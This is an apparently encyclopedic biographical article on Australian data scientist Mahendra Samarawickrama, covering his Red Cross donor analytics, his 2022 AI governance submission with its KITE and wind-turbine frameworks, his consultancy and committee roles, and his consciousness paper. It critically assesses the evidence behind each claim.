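# Mahendra Samarawickrama: career in data science and responsible AI

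## Education and data science work at the Australian Red Cross

Mahendra Samarawickrama is an Australian data scientist who trained as an electronics engineer in Sri Lanka, earned a doctorate in Sydney and later managed data science at the Australian Red Cross. He is a founding director of the Centre for Sustainable AI and has written on how organisations should govern artificial intelligence. In February 2022 the Australian Computer Society (ACS), the professional association for Australia's technology sector, named him ICT (information and communications technology) Professional of the Year.

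Much of the published material about Samarawickrama seems to come from a single text. The magazine profile Passion Vista's *Big-League Highflier, Benevolent, Humanitarian, Futurologist* shares whole sentences with the author's note in his *AI Governance and Ethics Framework for Sustainable AI and Sustainability* (2022), which he submitted to the Australian government. Both list his team's award nominations in the same order and end the list by calling all of these awards "prestigious national awards". A speaker page, ADAPT's *Dr. Mahendra Samarawickrama*, has the same list and remark. He probably supplied the wording himself, so the agreement among the three texts adds little evidence. University records, ACS's announcements, a Red Cross job advertisement and papers with other authors are better evidence. They confirm the outline of his career but fewer of the achievements.

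His work uses several terms from outside data science. Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI so that it is fair, safe, accountable and lawful. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the headings under which organisations report their effects on the world and how they run themselves. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 aims that United Nations member states adopted in 2015 for 2030. The Red Cross has its own, older code, the seven Fundamental Principles: humanity, impartiality, neutrality, independence, voluntary service, unity and universality. These principles guide all Australian Red Cross delegates, staff, volunteers and members, according to the organisation's job description *Information Management Coordinator (international humanitarian register)*.

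### Degrees and credentials

Passion Vista lists five degrees for Samarawickrama. The first two are an honours bachelor's (2009) and a master's (2011) in electronic and telecommunication engineering, both from the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka. The other three, all from 2018, are a PhD from the University of Sydney and master's degrees in business administration and project management from the University of Southern Queensland.

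The University of Moratuwa accepted Samarawickrama's master's thesis, *Performance evaluation of vision algorithms on FPGA*, in July 2010. Its library lists the author only as "Samarawickrama, MG", but a bookseller's page for a 2010 paperback with the same title gives his first name and the same abstract. An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture, so that many operations run at once. Samarawickrama built image-processing designs on FPGAs and timed them against ordinary processors. His design for preparing images ran nearly twice as fast as optimised software on an Intel Core 2 Duo, a common desktop processor of the time. The advantage disappeared for calculations that have to run one step after another, because the processors on the FPGA had a slower clock. In December 2010, he and his two supervisors, Rodrigo and Pasqual,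 published a conference paper, *Scalable FPGA-based multiprocessor architecture for real-time embedded vision*.

An online computer science bibliography lists his doctoral thesis as "Acceleration Techniques for Sparse Recovery Plane-Wave Decomposition of a Sound Field". Plane-wave decomposition treats recorded sound as a sum of flat wavefronts arriving from different directions. Sparse recovery looks for a small set of these waves that reproduces the recording, which helps engineers locate the sources of the sound. Samarawickrama sped up this slow calculation by running one of its two stages on an FPGA and the heavier stage on a computer that runs many threads at once. The doctorate so continued the hardware work he had begun at Moratuwa, although he describes it in interviews as a PhD in computer science.

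The bibliography lists the doctoral thesis as 2017, a year before the date in the profile, and the master's thesis has the same one-year gap. Universities often confer a degree some months after they accept the thesis, so the dates don't necessarily conflict.

Passion Vista mentions no employer between Samarawickrama's degrees and his work at the Red Cross. He did research for part of that time, as the bibliography includes a 2014 conference paper of his on acoustic imaging. The bibliography's earliest publications on donors and AI governance are from 2022.

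He usually puts the letters GAICD, MBA, SMIEEE and ACS(CP) after his name. The MBA is an academic degree, and the others are standings in professional bodies. GAICD stands for graduate member of the Australian Institute of Company Directors, SMIEEE for senior member of the engineering association IEEE, and ACS(CP) for certified professional of the ACS.

### The Red Cross role

The Australian Red Cross dates from 1914. Its *Supporting responsible AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2023) describes the organisation as an auxiliary to Australia's public authorities in humanitarian work, under a Royal Charter of 1941. It is one of 192 national societies linked by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC).

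Sources differ slightly on Samarawickrama's title at the Australian Red Cross, but "Manager" is better supported than "Senior Manager". ACS (2022), reporting his award, calls him Manager of Data Science and Analytics. The heading of a 2021 Hyperight interview, *Social justice and sustainability by leveraging data science and AI*, gives his title as "Senior Manager", but in the interview he introduces himself as the manager of the "AI, data science and analytics team".

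None of these sources gives the dates he joined or left the Red Cross. He had probably joined by 2020, because an online list of his work, Samarawickrama's *AI for Sustainability*, includes a 2020 summit talk on climate risks to Aboriginal communities, and in the 2021 interview he presented work on that subject as a Red Cross project. A research paper from October 2022 still gives the Red Cross as his affiliation. *A Conceptual Design of an AI-Enabled Decision Support System* (Alsolbi, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2023), a paper on donors to charities, gives his affiliation as the Centre for Sustainable AI, which suggests he left between those dates.

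The plainest account of the team's daily work is a January 2022 advertisement for a data analyst, which listed Samarawickrama as the contact for enquiries (Australian Red Cross, 2022). The analyst would produce reports, mine data and automate processes for the Engagement and Support Department, working with the staff who ran fundraising, customer experience, marketing, shops and first aid. The organisation wanted to personalise each person's experience using data on all their dealings with it, whether as donors, members, shoppers, volunteers or social media followers. This work is similar to customer analytics at a bank or retailer.

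That fits what Samarawickrama told Hyperight about his team's aims. He named "enhancing charity business for financing humanitarian operations" first, then sustainable humanitarian goals and social justice. The profiles reverse this order, opening with humanity and social justice and mentioning the supporters, as "customers", further down.

Two of the team's systems appear in IFRC's *RCRC Data Science*, a catalogue of projects shared among national societies. One is a churn model, which estimates how likely each donor is to stop giving so that the charity can approach them beforehand. The other recommends projects to donors to maximise what they give. The catalogue lists both under the development of national societies, separately from its sections on disasters and health. Many entries from other countries link to their code, while the two Australian entries provide a contact address. Neither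 includes figures for the accuracy of the predictions or the money raised.

Alongside this work, he developed two AI governance schemes, the KITE framework and the wind-turbine model, and proposed the Red Cross's seven Fundamental Principles as an ethical code for AI projects. He told Hyperight that impartiality can make AI processes unbiased and that neutrality makes room for diversity. The link between neutrality and diversity is weak, because neutrality in Red Cross usage means taking no side in a conflict, which has little to do with who is on a project team.

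### Volunteers, climate and the emblem

Samarawickrama also set up a team of volunteer data scientists. Passion Vista credits him with building it "from the ground up", and an IFRC training module gives this some support outside the profiles. *Data Science and Emerging Technologies* presents the Australian team as a model for other national societies and includes a planning sheet the Australians had filled in, a sample job description and a video. Samarawickrama co-wrote the module, so its endorsement is not fully independent, although the IFRC published it. The module does not include the number of volunteers or details of what they produced.

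Samarawickrama lists the purpose of the Red Cross's partnership with the University of New South Wales (UNSW) as "Data Innovation and Transformation". In the Hyperight interview, he introduced a recording of UNSW students talking about their thoughts and feelings on the programme. The recording is evidence that students took part, but neither the list nor the interview shows what they built or whether the Red Cross used it.

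Samarawickrama also lists two projects on the risks that climate change poses to First Nations peoples, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples of Australia. One is a mobile application to help them reduce those risks, and the other is a citizen-science project, in which members of the public gather data for research. He told Hyperight that the outcomes "can facilitate and mobilize" First Nations peoples as citizen scientists. He did not say whether the application had been released, give a number of users or name any community that had taken part.

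The last of these projects did not get past exploration in the accounts he gave. Samarawickrama's idea was to use AI and augmented reality, which overlays computer-generated information on a person's view of the world, to make people in a conflict more aware of the red cross emblem around them. The emblem protects medical staff, vehicles and buildings under international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought, but only if combatants see it. In 2021 he said that the possibilities "are being explored", but he included the work, like the climate project, in a list of "success stories". Hyperight was interviewing him to promote a conference where he was due to speak, and did not ask for results.

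### Research on donors

Measured results exist for one part of his work, a study of donors during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. In *The Effectiveness of Social Media Engagement Strategy on Disaster Fundraising*, Velivela, Tiwana and colleagues (2022) examined whether activity on the Australian Red Cross's Facebook page was associated with donations. Samarawickrama was the Red Cross author, and most of his co-authors were from the University of Technology Sydney.

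The group took the donations from October 2019 to March 2020, about A$200 million in all, and added them up by month. The single gifts ran from one cent to roughly A$7 million. They then set the monthly totals against twenty measures from the Facebook page, such as likes, shares, comments and the time people spent watching its videos. For each measure they calculated a Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and +1. At +1 the two quantities rise and fall together in a perfectly straight line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation between them. The strongest links were with video:

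| Facebook measure | Correlation with monthly donations |
|---|---|
| Seconds of video watched after a recommendation | 0.96 |
| Video views by followers of the page | 0.84 |
| Average seconds watched after a recommendation | 0.76 |
| Average seconds watched after a share | 0.63 |
| Seconds of video watched by followers | 0.62 |

The data do not support Velivela and colleagues' claim that the top figure is conclusive proof that recommendations work. Each correlation is based on six monthly points, so it has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only those in the first two rows do. When researchers try twenty measures, about one should pass this test by luck even if none is related to giving.

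The worsening fires could also explain the pattern, since they could have led more people both to watch Red Cross videos and to give money without the videos persuading anybody. Activity on the Facebook page climbed steeply in November, while donations took off in December and peaked in January. The group interpreted this as a delayed effect of the campaign. The delay is consistent with that interpretation, but also with people following news of the disaster first and giving once its scale was clear. To distinguish between the two explanations, the Red Cross would have needed a comparison, for instance between regions that saw a given video and regions that did not.

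A companion study, *Analysing Donors' Behaviour in Non-profit Organisations for Disaster Resilience* (Rajapaksha and Chan, 2022), compared the same season's donations with Facebook interactions and Google search trends. The paper is also listed in Samarawickrama's bibliography. It concludes that social media campaigns are effective in encouraging online donations through a dedicated website, though the study is presented as exploratory.

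He also worked on a tool to help charities act on such findings. In *Analyzing Donors Behaviors in Nonprofit Organizations*, Alsolbi, Agarwarl and colleagues planned a decision support system, software that gives managers data and predictions to inform their decisions. To show the need for it, they cite a figure that only 19% of donors give a second time. Their chapter sets out a method in six phases, from defining the problem to publishing the results, and they had by then held two informal interviews with people from nonprofit organisations. For the 2023 paper, Alsolbi and colleagues asked nonprofit staff about the design and, based on their answers, recommended that the system be efficient, effective, flexible and usable. They left a practical version to future research.

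### The IFRC data playbook and early articles

The module that features the volunteer team is part of the IFRC's data playbook, a collection of exercises, slides and handouts for teaching humanitarian staff to work with data. Passion Vista calls Samarawickrama a co-author of the playbook, and the IFRC's attributions support this claim. The IFRC credits module 10 to him, Jenny Paola Yela-Bello and the playbook's other contributors. It lists him as sole developer of the exercise on humanitarian objectives and as co-developer, with Yela-Bello, of the exercises on sustainable goals and on diversity, equity and inclusion.

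In the first exercise, two to eight people spend 40 minutes discussing why data science matters to humanitarian work, using the IFRC's strategy for 2030 and the SDGs as a guide. A later exercise covers why AI needs ethical governance, in sentences that also appear in his Hyperight interview, and then the wind-turbine model. The module also includes a guide to building a data science model and a worked analysis of donor churn that participants can run themselves. Teams use a planning template to write down the donor's problem, the value to the organisation, a measure of success and a hypothesis to test.

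Participants in the module learn that AI can support 79% of the 17 goals, but this figure refers to the detailed targets beneath the goals. In his 2022 submission, Samarawickrama writes that AI could help with 134 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). The exercise unfortunately omits the second figure, even though the lesson is meant to start an argument about risks and benefits.

Samarawickrama's earlier articles were also on practical subjects. He lists two on COVID-19, one of which presents a framework for quickly building models of pandemic data so that more people could take part in the analysis. Two others are about customers, one on data science and customer emotions and the other on how AI could help brands create content. None of the four appears in the seven-item bibliography of his academic work.

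### The 2022 ACS award

The clearest outside recognition of Samarawickrama's Red Cross years was the ICT Professional of the Year award, which he won at the ACS Digital Disruptors Awards at the Hilton Hotel in Sydney on 23 February 2022. The other finalists were Damien Charles and Warren Milward. According to ACS's *2022 Digital Disruptors revealed* (2022), a panel of 29 judges led by Steve Godbee of IBM judged the awards in a nine-month national process.

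The judges' reasons for choosing Samarawickrama are less clear. The release reports what they admired about one other winner, the social enterprise auticon, but for Samarawickrama it prints a short biography. The biography calls him a senior leader with "rich experience across a wide range of people, cultures, technologies and governance", a phrase that also appears in his ADAPT speaker profile. The award shows that a panel from his profession preferred him to two other finalists, but it cannot be used to assess any particular project.

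His team was also a finalist in the category for service transformation by not-for-profit organisations. The other finalists were Humanitix, a ticketing platform that gives its profits to disadvantaged children, and the winner, Missions Connect, which uses virtual reality to record heritage sites connected with the Stolen Generations, the Aboriginal children whom Australian authorities took from their families. ACS reported 27 finalists across all categories in its news report and 28 in its press release; the published list has 27 entries.

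Three more honours from 2021 are supported only by the text of the Passion Vista and ADAPT profiles. The team was a finalist for a diversity, equity and inclusion prize at the IoT Awards and for best use of technology at the Ashton Media CX (customer experience) Awards. It also "contributed to winning" CX Team of the Year at the Ashton Media awards, which suggests that the prize went to a larger group at the Red Cross.

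## The 2022 submission on AI governance and the KITE framework

Three weeks after Samarawickrama won the ACS award, the Australian government asked the public how it should regulate AI. His submission, which he also posted as a preprint that October, is his main work on the subject. In it, he argues that AI ethics must rest on human ethics and offers company directors two schemes for governing AI, the KITE framework and the wind-turbine model.

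### The consultation

In its issues paper *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022), the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked how regulation could help the country adopt AI and automated decision making, in which software makes all or part of a decision, for example when processing a tax return. Several of the paper's ten questions were about obstacles, such as overlapping rules and laws that assume older technology. The department also asked whether Australia needed new rules to limit the risks, whether automation would harm vulnerable groups, when AI was inappropriate and which foreign laws the country should consider adopting.

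The issues paper set a deadline of 22 April 2022, but the consultation stayed open until 20 May (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation*, 2022). The industry department took over the work that July. In a later briefing to its minister, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) said the government's consultation on AI regulation began in March 2022. After another round of consultation in 2023, the government said it would consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses.

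No government document appears to cite Samarawickrama's reply. His profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) credits him with having "supported the development of national AI policies". Anyone could respond to the consultation, so the submission alone does not show that he influenced policy. His response was also unusual because most of the department's questions were about law, while his recommendations are mainly for people who run organisations. In the conclusion he calls the text "this book", which suggests that he was writing for a wider readership too.

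### Human choices and human ethics

Samarawickrama thinks AI differs from every earlier technology in its ability to make decisions. He traces those decisions back to people, who choose what a system learns from and what it is for, and argues that the ethics of AI therefore has to rest on human ethics.

His example is linear regression, one of the simplest methods in data science. A regression takes known cases, such as the heights and weights of a group of people, and finds the straight line that best predicts one quantity from the other. The computer calculates the line, but people first decide whom to measure, what to record, whether to use a straight line when a curve might fit better, and what "best" means. Usually the best line is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, where an error is the gap between the prediction and the true value.

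Samarawickrama concludes that organisations should treat AI as a capability that people use rather than as an agent in its own right. The practical advantage is that a person remains responsible for what the system does. The government's eight voluntary AI ethics principles from 2019 have a similar aim, since under them the people responsible for each phase of a system should be identifiable.

But the conclusion is hard to reconcile with his starting point, that AI is unlike other technology because it can decide autonomously. Autonomy is much of what people mean by an agent. Regression is also the easiest case for his argument, because a line has only two numbers, its slope and its height, and anyone can check where they came from. Larger systems can pick up behaviour that nobody chose, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet warned in its paper that machines which gather their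 own data can acquire society's biases. People's choices still shape such a system, but it is much harder to trace a particular decision back to one of those choices.

### When a model fits most people

Samarawickrama warns that a model fitted to everyone can fail a minority. An invented example, not from his submission, shows how this happens. A model predicts a quantity *y* from a measurement *x* for 100 people. For 90 of them, *y* = *x*, and for the other ten, *y* = *x* + 5. The spread of *x* is the same in both groups.

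In both groups *y* rises by one whenever *x* does, so the least-squares line has a slope of one. Its intercept is the average of the two groups' intercepts, weighted by group size, which gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The line is therefore *y* = *x* + 0.5. Its error is 0.5 for each person in the larger group and 4.5 for each person in the smaller group, nine times as much. The average error is only 0.9, so someone who checked only that figure could think the model was good for everybody.

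Other definitions of the "best" line give different results:

| Rule for choosing the line | Line | Error for the 90 | Error for the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total of squared errors | *y* = *x* + 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Smallest total of plain errors | *y* = *x* | 0 | 5 |
| Smallest error for the worst-off person | *y* = *x* + 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each row applies a different rule to the same data. This supports Samarawickrama's point about human choice, because no calculation can determine which rule is fair. The model can avoid the trade-off here by recording which group each person belongs to and using a separate line for each group, which produces no errors. The organisation must then collect that information, which may be sensitive, and justify treating the groups differently.

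Samarawickrama's example is the body-mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors commonly classify adults with an index of 25 or more as overweight. He cites a 2003 study that compared how the index relates to body fat in Australians of Aboriginal and European ancestry. If the relation differs between the two groups, the same threshold marks a different level of body fat in each. Doctors who use a threshold based mostly on the majority can then give Aboriginal patients the wrong advice.

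### Diversity as a remedy

To remedy biased choices, Samarawickrama proposes having a more diverse group of people make them. He uses "diverse" to describe groups, not individuals. In 2021 he shared with Hyperight the saying "Neither a person nor an apple can be diverse", which compares a group of people to a basket of different fruit.

The submission cites an article by Scott Page, a social scientist known for a formula about group estimates. When several people estimate a number and the group uses their average, the formula is:

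*squared error of the group = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates*

The variance measures how far the estimates spread around their own average. Suppose the true number is 10 and two people guess 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their guesses average 11 and each is 3 away from it, so the variance is 9. The group's squared error is 10 − 9 = 1, smaller than either member's. If both had guessed 14, the variance would have been zero and the group would have done no better than its members.

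The formula shows the value of different estimates, which is narrower than the value of different backgrounds. People with different backgrounds can share a mistaken assumption, and project teams usually decide by discussion rather than by averaging numbers. In the example of the 100 people, a diverse team that used least squares would get the same line as any other team. It would do better only if someone thought to check the errors for each group. A diverse team may well be more likely to think of that, which is probably the best argument for Samarawickrama's remedy.

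Samarawickrama has published little evidence on whether the KITE framework works. In *Keeping AI honest*, a March 2022 article in *Company Director* magazine, he reported that the Red Cross's AI projects became "more representative, diverse, equitable and inclusive" once volunteers joined them. He gave no figures on who took part or whether the systems made fewer biased decisions.

The ethical theory behind the remedy has a more basic problem. Samarawickrama contrasts utilitarianism with consequentialism, but philosophers class utilitarianism as a kind of consequentialism. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and utilitarians are consequentialists who aim for the largest total of everyone's wellbeing. Philosophers usually contrast consequentialism with theories of duty, which rule out some actions even when the results would be good.

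This affects his advice as well as his terminology. If harm is proportional to error, a utilitarian would choose the second line in the table because it has the smallest total error. That line has no error for the majority and puts all of it on the minority, which is the outcome Samarawickrama wants to prevent. The Red Cross principles he recommends are closer to duties. Impartiality, for instance, requires aid workers to help people according to need alone.

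### The case for urgency

Before presenting his schemes, Samarawickrama gives several reasons why organisations need them. One, he says, is that 85% of AI projects will fail because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. He cites a February 2018 press release from Gartner, a technology research firm, but Gartner predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" for those reasons, not that they would fail.

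His wording moved further from Gartner's over time. He told Hyperight in 2021 that 85% of projects would fail by 2022, which kept Gartner's date but replaced erroneous outcomes with failure. In *Company Director* he wrote that 85% do fail, and in the submission he presented the figure as a research finding. Gartner's wording, though only a forecast, would have suited his argument better, because a failed project mostly costs its owner money, while one with erroneous outcomes may go into use and harm other people.

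His figures for the SDG targets that AI could help (134) or hinder (59) are accurate. They come from a 2020 paper in *Nature Communications* by Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues, based on expert consensus about the published evidence. There are only 169 targets, so AI could both help and hinder at least 24 of them. The figures do not measure how much AI might affect each target.

Samarawickrama also writes that no government had yet passed an AI law, citing a 2019 article by the philosopher Luciano Floridi that was already three years old. The issues paper he was answering mentions the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI regulation and China's August 2021 proposals for rules on recommendation algorithms. The Chinese rules took effect on 1 March 2022, before the consultation opened, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Directors who use his schemes today therefore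 also have legal duties to consider, and neither scheme has a heading for them.

### The KITE framework

Samarawickrama organises his advice around the Golden Circle, a leadership model in which an organisation asks why it does something before it asks how and what. KITE is meant to help directors answer the "why" by examining an AI project along four dimensions: AI, organisation, society and sustainability. He calls it an "abstraction framework" because directors can use the same four dimensions however complicated the technology is.

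The links between the dimensions matter as much as the dimensions themselves. The submission gives the example of the cloud, where organisations rent computing power in large data centres. The cloud is convenient and easy to expand, but sending data to it from large numbers of devices uses energy and adds to carbon emissions. Samarawickrama mentions fog computing, which processes more of the data near the devices, as a response. A board that considered only the AI dimension could overlook the energy use and emissions, but one that also considered sustainability should ask about them.

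The submission does not list questions for each dimension. ADAPT's *Reducing bias in AI with Dr Mahendra Samarawickrama*, a short summary of a conference interview, gives a little more detail on how he applies KITE. The organisation decides how much risk it will accept, chooses a framework of social justice and then works on a solution across people, technology and processes. Choosing the framework of justice is the hardest of these steps. A board that wants the least total error would choose a different line in the table above from a board that wants to protect the worst-off person, and KITE provides no way to decide between these aims.

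The Red Cross's model of donor churn can show what KITE might add in practice. Each heading could lead a director to sensible questions, though the director has to come up with them. Under AI, the director could ask how often the model is wrong and for which donors, and under organisation, who decides what to do with a prediction. Under society, the director might ask whether the charity will end up pressing people who can no longer afford to give, and under sustainability, whether it will lose donors' trust by appealing to them repeatedly.

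### The wind-turbine model

The wind-turbine model covers the "how" and the "what". Samarawickrama compares an organisation's AI work to a small turbine with a tail, which turns it to face the wind. He described a version for the Red Cross to Hyperight in 2021 and made it more general in the submission:

| Part of the turbine | Red Cross version, 2021 | Submission, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | Red Cross leadership and guidelines | Operations and management |
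| Rotor blades | The seven Fundamental Principles | Values and policies, such as the seven principles |
| Wheels in the gearbox | Community, partners and volunteers | Community, partners and volunteers |
| Generator | Data and AI capabilities | Data and AI capabilities |

In both versions, the turbine faces humanitarian needs, risks and suffering. The blades represent the organisation's values and meet these first, so values shape the response before any technology is involved. The gearbox represents people, who pass the effort on to the generator, which turns it into what Samarawickrama calls AI innovation and transformation for sustainability.

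The 2021 version is easier to follow. Its tail represents leadership, which points the Red Cross towards people in need just as a tail points a turbine into the wind. In the submission, the tail represents operations and management, so the managers whom directors are supposed to oversee seem to set the direction. The board has no place on the turbine. Real turbines also have brakes, but the model has no part for stopping a system that causes harm.

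The gearbox reflects the model's origins. Samarawickrama wrote in *Company Director* that his Red Cross team first designed both schemes for the charity's work with volunteers, partners and businesses. The Data Innovation Summit, a conference where he presented the ethical framework, described it as a way for organisations to work together on their corporate social responsibilities. Community, partners and volunteers were natural parts of the gearbox for a charity to include. A bank or a retailer has few volunteers, and would need to decide whether to include its staff, customers or suppliers in place of volunteers.

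### Use as a checklist

Samarawickrama does not report a trial of either scheme or give a method for scoring a project. Two directors could apply KITE correctly to the same system and reach opposite conclusions. In *Company Director* he presents the volunteer team and the climate project with First Nations peoples as case studies of the framework. They show the kind of work he had in mind, but he does not compare them with projects run without KITE.

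The schemes can still work as a checklist for company directors, many of whom have no technical training. KITE could prompt a board to discuss an AI project's purpose and its effects on outsiders before approving the budget. The wind-turbine model could help the board notice that nobody has consulted the community or that the project has no stated values. Neither scheme is enough by itself. The government's 2019 principles include privacy, transparency and a timely way to challenge a decision, none of which is among KITE's four dimensions or the turbine's parts. Directors would do better to use the government's list for safeguards and KITE for the earlier question of why the organisation wants AI.

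### The claim of United Nations adoption

The *Mahendra Samarawickrama* profile claims that the United Nations adopted KITE "to guide sustainable AI transformation", but does not name a document, a UN body or a date. The page carries a disclaimer that opinions on the site are not necessarily the official views of the OECD.

The submission supports a more modest claim. Its only UN source for KITE is an October 2021 post on the UN World Data Forum blog, listed under Samarawickrama's name. The forum is a conference on using data to track and achieve the SDGs. Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office hosted it in Bern from 3 to 6 October that year, according to IISD's *Bern Forum Sets Out Vision for World with Data We Trust*. The post is a reasonable sign that the organisers thought his idea worth publishing, but it does not commit the UN to using KITE.

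Later descriptions are stronger. In March 2022 Samarawickrama wrote that the framework "was recommended in the UN World Data Forum", without saying who had recommended it. After the ACS award, SBS Sinhala, the Sinhala-language service of an Australian public broadcaster, called him a Sri Lankan "praised by UN" in a headline, but the text beneath it does not explain what the praise was for. The OECD profile then uses the word "adopted".

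If the UN had adopted the framework, a resolution, guideline or programme would normally name it. No such document appears to be public, so the claim remains unsupported. The use of his work by the IFRC, which is not part of the UN, is better documented, since the IFRC's data playbook teaches the wind-turbine model in the module he co-wrote.

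## The Centre for Sustainable AI, professional committees and present role

Samarawickrama now directs the Centre for Sustainable AI, an advisory firm in New South Wales. His OECD profile, *Mahendra Samarawickrama*, listed this as his only job title in January 2026. FST's *Dr. Mahendra Samarawickrama*, a speaker page for an October 2024 financial services conference, gives him the longer title "Director - AI Assurance and Responsible AI". Since leaving the Red Cross, he has also volunteered on expert committees and written papers on the physics of consciousness.

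### The centres

The firm began while he was still at the Red Cross. In the author's note to his October 2022 submission, Samarawickrama calls himself a founding director of both the Centre for Sustainable AI and a Centre for Ethical AI. His later biographies mention only the Centre for Sustainable AI. The Centre for Ethical AI seems to have no website, staff list or publications, and it is unclear whether it closed, merged with the other centre or ever did any work.

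The National AI Centre, part of Australia's industry department, gives the fullest description of the surviving centre in its directory of AI businesses. The entry, *The Centre for Sustainable AI*, describes a "strategic advisory firm" with the tagline AIESG, which combines AI and ESG. The firm offers ethics training, audits, checklists and assessments of the risks an algorithm poses. It also offers compliance mapping, which matches each legal requirement to the part of a client's AI work it affects. Compliance mapping covers the legal duties that Samarawickrama's own two governance schemes leave out.

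The firm offers to align clients' systems with the European Union's AI Act, the OECD AI Principles, IEEE standards and the SDGs. The AI Act is a law with fines, and a company could break it while meeting the other three. The OECD principles are recommendations, IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and the SDGs are goals that governments set for themselves.

Organisations supply the text for their own listings in the National AI Centre's *AI Directory*, which is on a government website. Under the directory's terms, they are responsible for the text's accuracy, and a listing is not an endorsement. The directory listed 1,014 organisations in May 2026.

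The entry describes an approach combining law, philosophy and data science, which would usually take several people, but it does not mention Samarawickrama or any other staff. It also gives no clients, funding or founding date. The word "centre" suggests a research institute, but there is little evidence of research. The 2023 paper on a decision support system for charities lists the centre as Samarawickrama's affiliation, but the work began while he was at the Red Cross.

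Passion Vista names him as founding director of a third body, the Australian Centre for Consciousness Studies. Papers from 2023 and 2025 list it as his affiliation under the name "Centre for Consciousness Studies, Australia". He is the only author of these papers and gives a personal email address, so the centre may consist of one person. It is separate from M3CS, a similarly named centre at Monash University that has an A$12 million philanthropic grant.

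The FST page also lists him as a director of Meta61, apparently a metaverse (shared virtual worlds) business. The page describes his work there only in general terms, as combining the metaverse, AI and blockchain to change customer experience. None of these sources gives a business registration number for Meta61 or the three centres.

### The OECD expert group

His best-documented committee role is at the OECD, which lists him as a member of its Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability. He belongs to the group as part of the "technical community", alongside members from governments, companies, unions and civil society.

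The group is part of a network of AI experts that the OECD created in 2019. Under the network's terms of reference (OECD, 2024), government delegates and stakeholder groups can nominate an expert, and the group's co-chairs decide whether to issue an invitation. The co-chairs or OECD staff can also approach someone directly, for specialised knowledge or to balance the membership. The profile does not show which route Samarawickrama took.

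Membership lasts one year, and the co-chairs renew it based on attendance, interest and the expertise the group needs. Members are unpaid. They meet by video for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks and do some work in between. They do not represent the OECD, and the expert groups cannot issue official guidance.

Their advice can still reach official documents. According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*, the group compares the main frameworks for managing AI risk and looks for ways to make them compatible. Its work on advice for companies about how to identify, prevent and remedy harm from AI became the basis of the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a project that two official OECD committees oversaw.

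How much Samarawickrama contributed to the guidance is unknown. The group has over 100 members, and the foreword does not name them. The lack of a credit is only weak evidence that he contributed little, because the OECD's public meeting summaries do not attribute remarks unless the participant agrees to be quoted. Under the rules, the co-chairs aim for unanimity but can accept the agreement of just over half the participants, so a single member cannot block a recommendation.

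### IEEE and the other memberships

A seat on an IEEE standards committee could also give him influence, since manufacturers and software companies often build to IEEE standards, but the evidence that he holds one is weaker. His OECD profile lists him on the "IEEE AI Standards Committee", working on risk management, accountability and safeguards that keep a human involved in decisions, but does not name a standard or working group. No IEEE standard crediting him appears to be public. His senior membership of IEEE is a professional grade that engineers apply for based on their experience, and it does not include a committee seat.

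His other posts are advisory, educational or open to anyone:

| Role | What it involves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Advisory Council | Apparently an opt-in panel of readers who answer surveys | His biographies |
| Global AI Ethics Institute, expert | Contributing to a think tank on AI ethics | His biographies |
| European AI Alliance, member | Taking part in an open forum set up by the European Commission | FST speaker page |
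| Data Science and AI Association of Australia, adviser | Advising on a hackathon | ADAPT speaker page |
| UNSW business school, industry mentor | Mentoring | His biographies |
| University of Technology Sydney (UTS), visiting scholar | An honorary research post | UTS |

Readers could mistake the Harvard "advisory council" for a board that guides the magazine. His role at the Data Science and AI Association is also smaller than it sounds. Passion Vista calls him an adviser to the association, but ADAPT specifies that he advised its Data for Social Good hackathon, a short event where teams build software. A later speaker page, Foundry's *Dr Mahendra Samarawickrama*, does not mention the role.

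UTS's *Unifying matter, energy and consciousness* (2023) confirms Samarawickrama's post there, describing him as an honorary visiting scholar in the School of Computer Science who has contributed to its research on data science and AI. On his website, he also lists guest lectures in a UTS data analytics course and in an MBA course on AI at the University of Sri Jayewardenepura in Sri Lanka.

The OECD profile and texts that share its wording also claim that he has contributed to initiatives with the conservation organisation WWF, but the profile does not name a project, country or date. Its claim about national AI policies also covers "guardrails for emerging technologies", but his only known contribution is the 2022 submission.

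### A physics of consciousness

Samarawickrama presented his first paper on consciousness at a physics conference in September 2022. The American Institute of Physics published it a year later in the conference's proceedings as *Unifying Matter, Energy and Consciousness* (2023).

He starts by assuming that a person is aware of only one piece of information at a time, although the brain processes sight, sound and the other senses in parallel. On this assumption, consciousness is a fast sequence of moments, and he defines one cycle as the shortest time in which an observer can become aware of a change.

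Next he assumes that consciousness is electromagnetic energy that can behave as a wave or as a particle. Physics has a formula for the energy of each. A wave of frequency *f* has energy *hf*, where *h* is Planck's constant. A particle with rest mass *m*, moving at speed *v*, has energy *mc²*/√(1 − *v²*/*c²*), where *c* is the speed of light. Samarawickrama sets the two equal:

*hf* = *mc²* / √(1 − *v²*/*c²*)

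He writes that this equation "unifies matter, energy and consciousness". The algebra is correct, but the same equation holds for any particle with mass. It becomes an equation about consciousness only because he calls *f* the frequency of consciousness and *m* its rest mass. He does not measure either quantity or propose an experiment to do so.

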